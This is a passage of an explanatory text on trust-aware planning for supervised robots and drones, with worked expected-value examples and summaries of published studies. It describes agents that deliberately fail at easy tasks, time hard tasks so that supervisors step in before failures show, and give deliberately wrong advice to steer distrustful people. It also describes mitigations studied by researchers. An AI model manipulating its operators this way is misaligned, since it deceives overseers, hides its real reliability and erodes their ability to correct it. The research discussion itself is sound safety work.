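An agent can also plan around the operator's trust, which it can't observe. Engineers treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the agent assigns probabilities to whatever it can't observe and updates them as evidence arrives, in this case whether the operator intervenes. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) updates the trust estimate from incidents on the route, whether the robot handled them, and whether the human supervisor took over.

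Suppose a drone has to inspect three insulators in the open and one beside a live wire. An operator with high trust lets it fly beside the wire 90 percent of the time, and one with low trust 30 percent. If both levels of trust are equally likely, the chance that the operator allows the flight is 0.6. If the operator allows it, the probability that the operator has high trust rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

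The agent can use this to choose the order of its tasks. Suppose a successful flight beside the wire is worth 3 and a takeover 0. Flying there first then has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If three good flights in the open raise the probability of high trust to 0.8, the chance of permission becomes 0.78, and flying beside the wire last has an expected value of 0.78 × 3 = 2.34. So the agent does the open flights first to build trust.

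In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a robot arm took people's trust into account while clearing a table. It moved three plastic bottles and a can before it tried a wine glass, while a robot that ignored trust began with the glass. In an online test with 201 people, participants stopped the trust-aware robot 31 percent less often than the other robot when it reached for the glass. In a test with 20 people and a real arm, they stopped it 71 percent less often. The robot never failed in these tests, so more trust was always better.

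The best order reverses if the agent is bad at the hard task. Suppose the drone fails beside the wire nine times in ten, and a failure scores −9. Permission to fly there is now worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8. Doing the hard task last, with a 0.78 chance of permission, is worth −6.1, and doing it first is worth −4.7, so the agent should do it first, while the operator is still wary and more likely to take over.

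The researchers also gave the robot arm the option of failing on purpose. In simulation it tried the can first, to test the person's trust. If the person let it carry on, the robot deliberately failed at the bottles so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. No participant worked with a robot that followed this plan. The researchers explain that their robot could not speak, but a drone with a display could warn the operator that it often fails near wires. Deliberate failures would also mislead the operator into thinking the agent is bad at easy tasks. The model can't account for this because it treats trust as a single number for everything the robot does.

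### Trust the agent has not earned

An agent that is rewarded for trust itself may learn to hide its weaknesses. The table-clearing study simulated such a robot, again with a 90 percent chance of failing at the glass. It went for the glass first, because people were most likely to step in then and so would not see it fail. It scored −1.65 on average, against −1.36 for the robot that planned for the task. A drone agent with the same reward could leave the hardest insulators for moments when the operator was likely to take over, so its record would show few failures.

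An agent that isn't rewarded for trust can still learn to manipulate it if it assumes that distrustful operators do the opposite of what it advises. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that checks 15 sites for danger and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. One version of the robot's planner assumes that a distrustful person ignores the advice, and the other assumes that the person does the opposite. The second planner learned to give deliberately wrong advice when trust was low. It also tried to lower trust further, because it could steer a person who reliably did the opposite as easily as one who obeyed.

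To discourage this manipulation, Guo and colleagues give the robot a bonus for advice that turns out to be right. The bonus is about 30 points at the first site and shrinks to almost nothing at the last. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus barely lowered the mission score. When trust started at 0.33, it raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35, but the average mission score fell from −768 to −833 because the robot gave up a manipulation that worked. The manipulation could still return at the last site, where the bonus was negligible and trust could no longer affect later sites.

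This strategy works only if people do the opposite of advice they distrust, an assumption Guo and colleagues base on research into how people deal with each other. In simulations where trust started low and the person merely ignored the advice, the planner that expected the person to do the opposite scored −809, worse than the −711 scored by the planner with the correct model. The assumption needs testing on operators before anyone builds it into an agent.

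In the simulation, the agent gets the bonus only for correct advice, so it can't earn it by charming the operator. Real operators also respond to faces, reputations and promises, and an agent rewarded for high trust ratings could learn to use any of these to raise them. Leaving trust out of the reward is safer, so that it counts only through its effect on the task, as with the better of the two table-clearing robots.

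Williams and colleagues plan a feedback loop that estimates a supervisor's trust during the mission and adjusts the robots' behaviour to bring that trust to an appropriate level. Their models of typical supervisors allow the software to make predictions about new ones. The loop would still need a target level of trust, and the right target depends on how reliable the agent is at that moment. If the pothole agent's accuracy dropped in the rain and the agent did not detect the drop, the loop would act to raise the operator's trust when the operator was right to doubt the agent.
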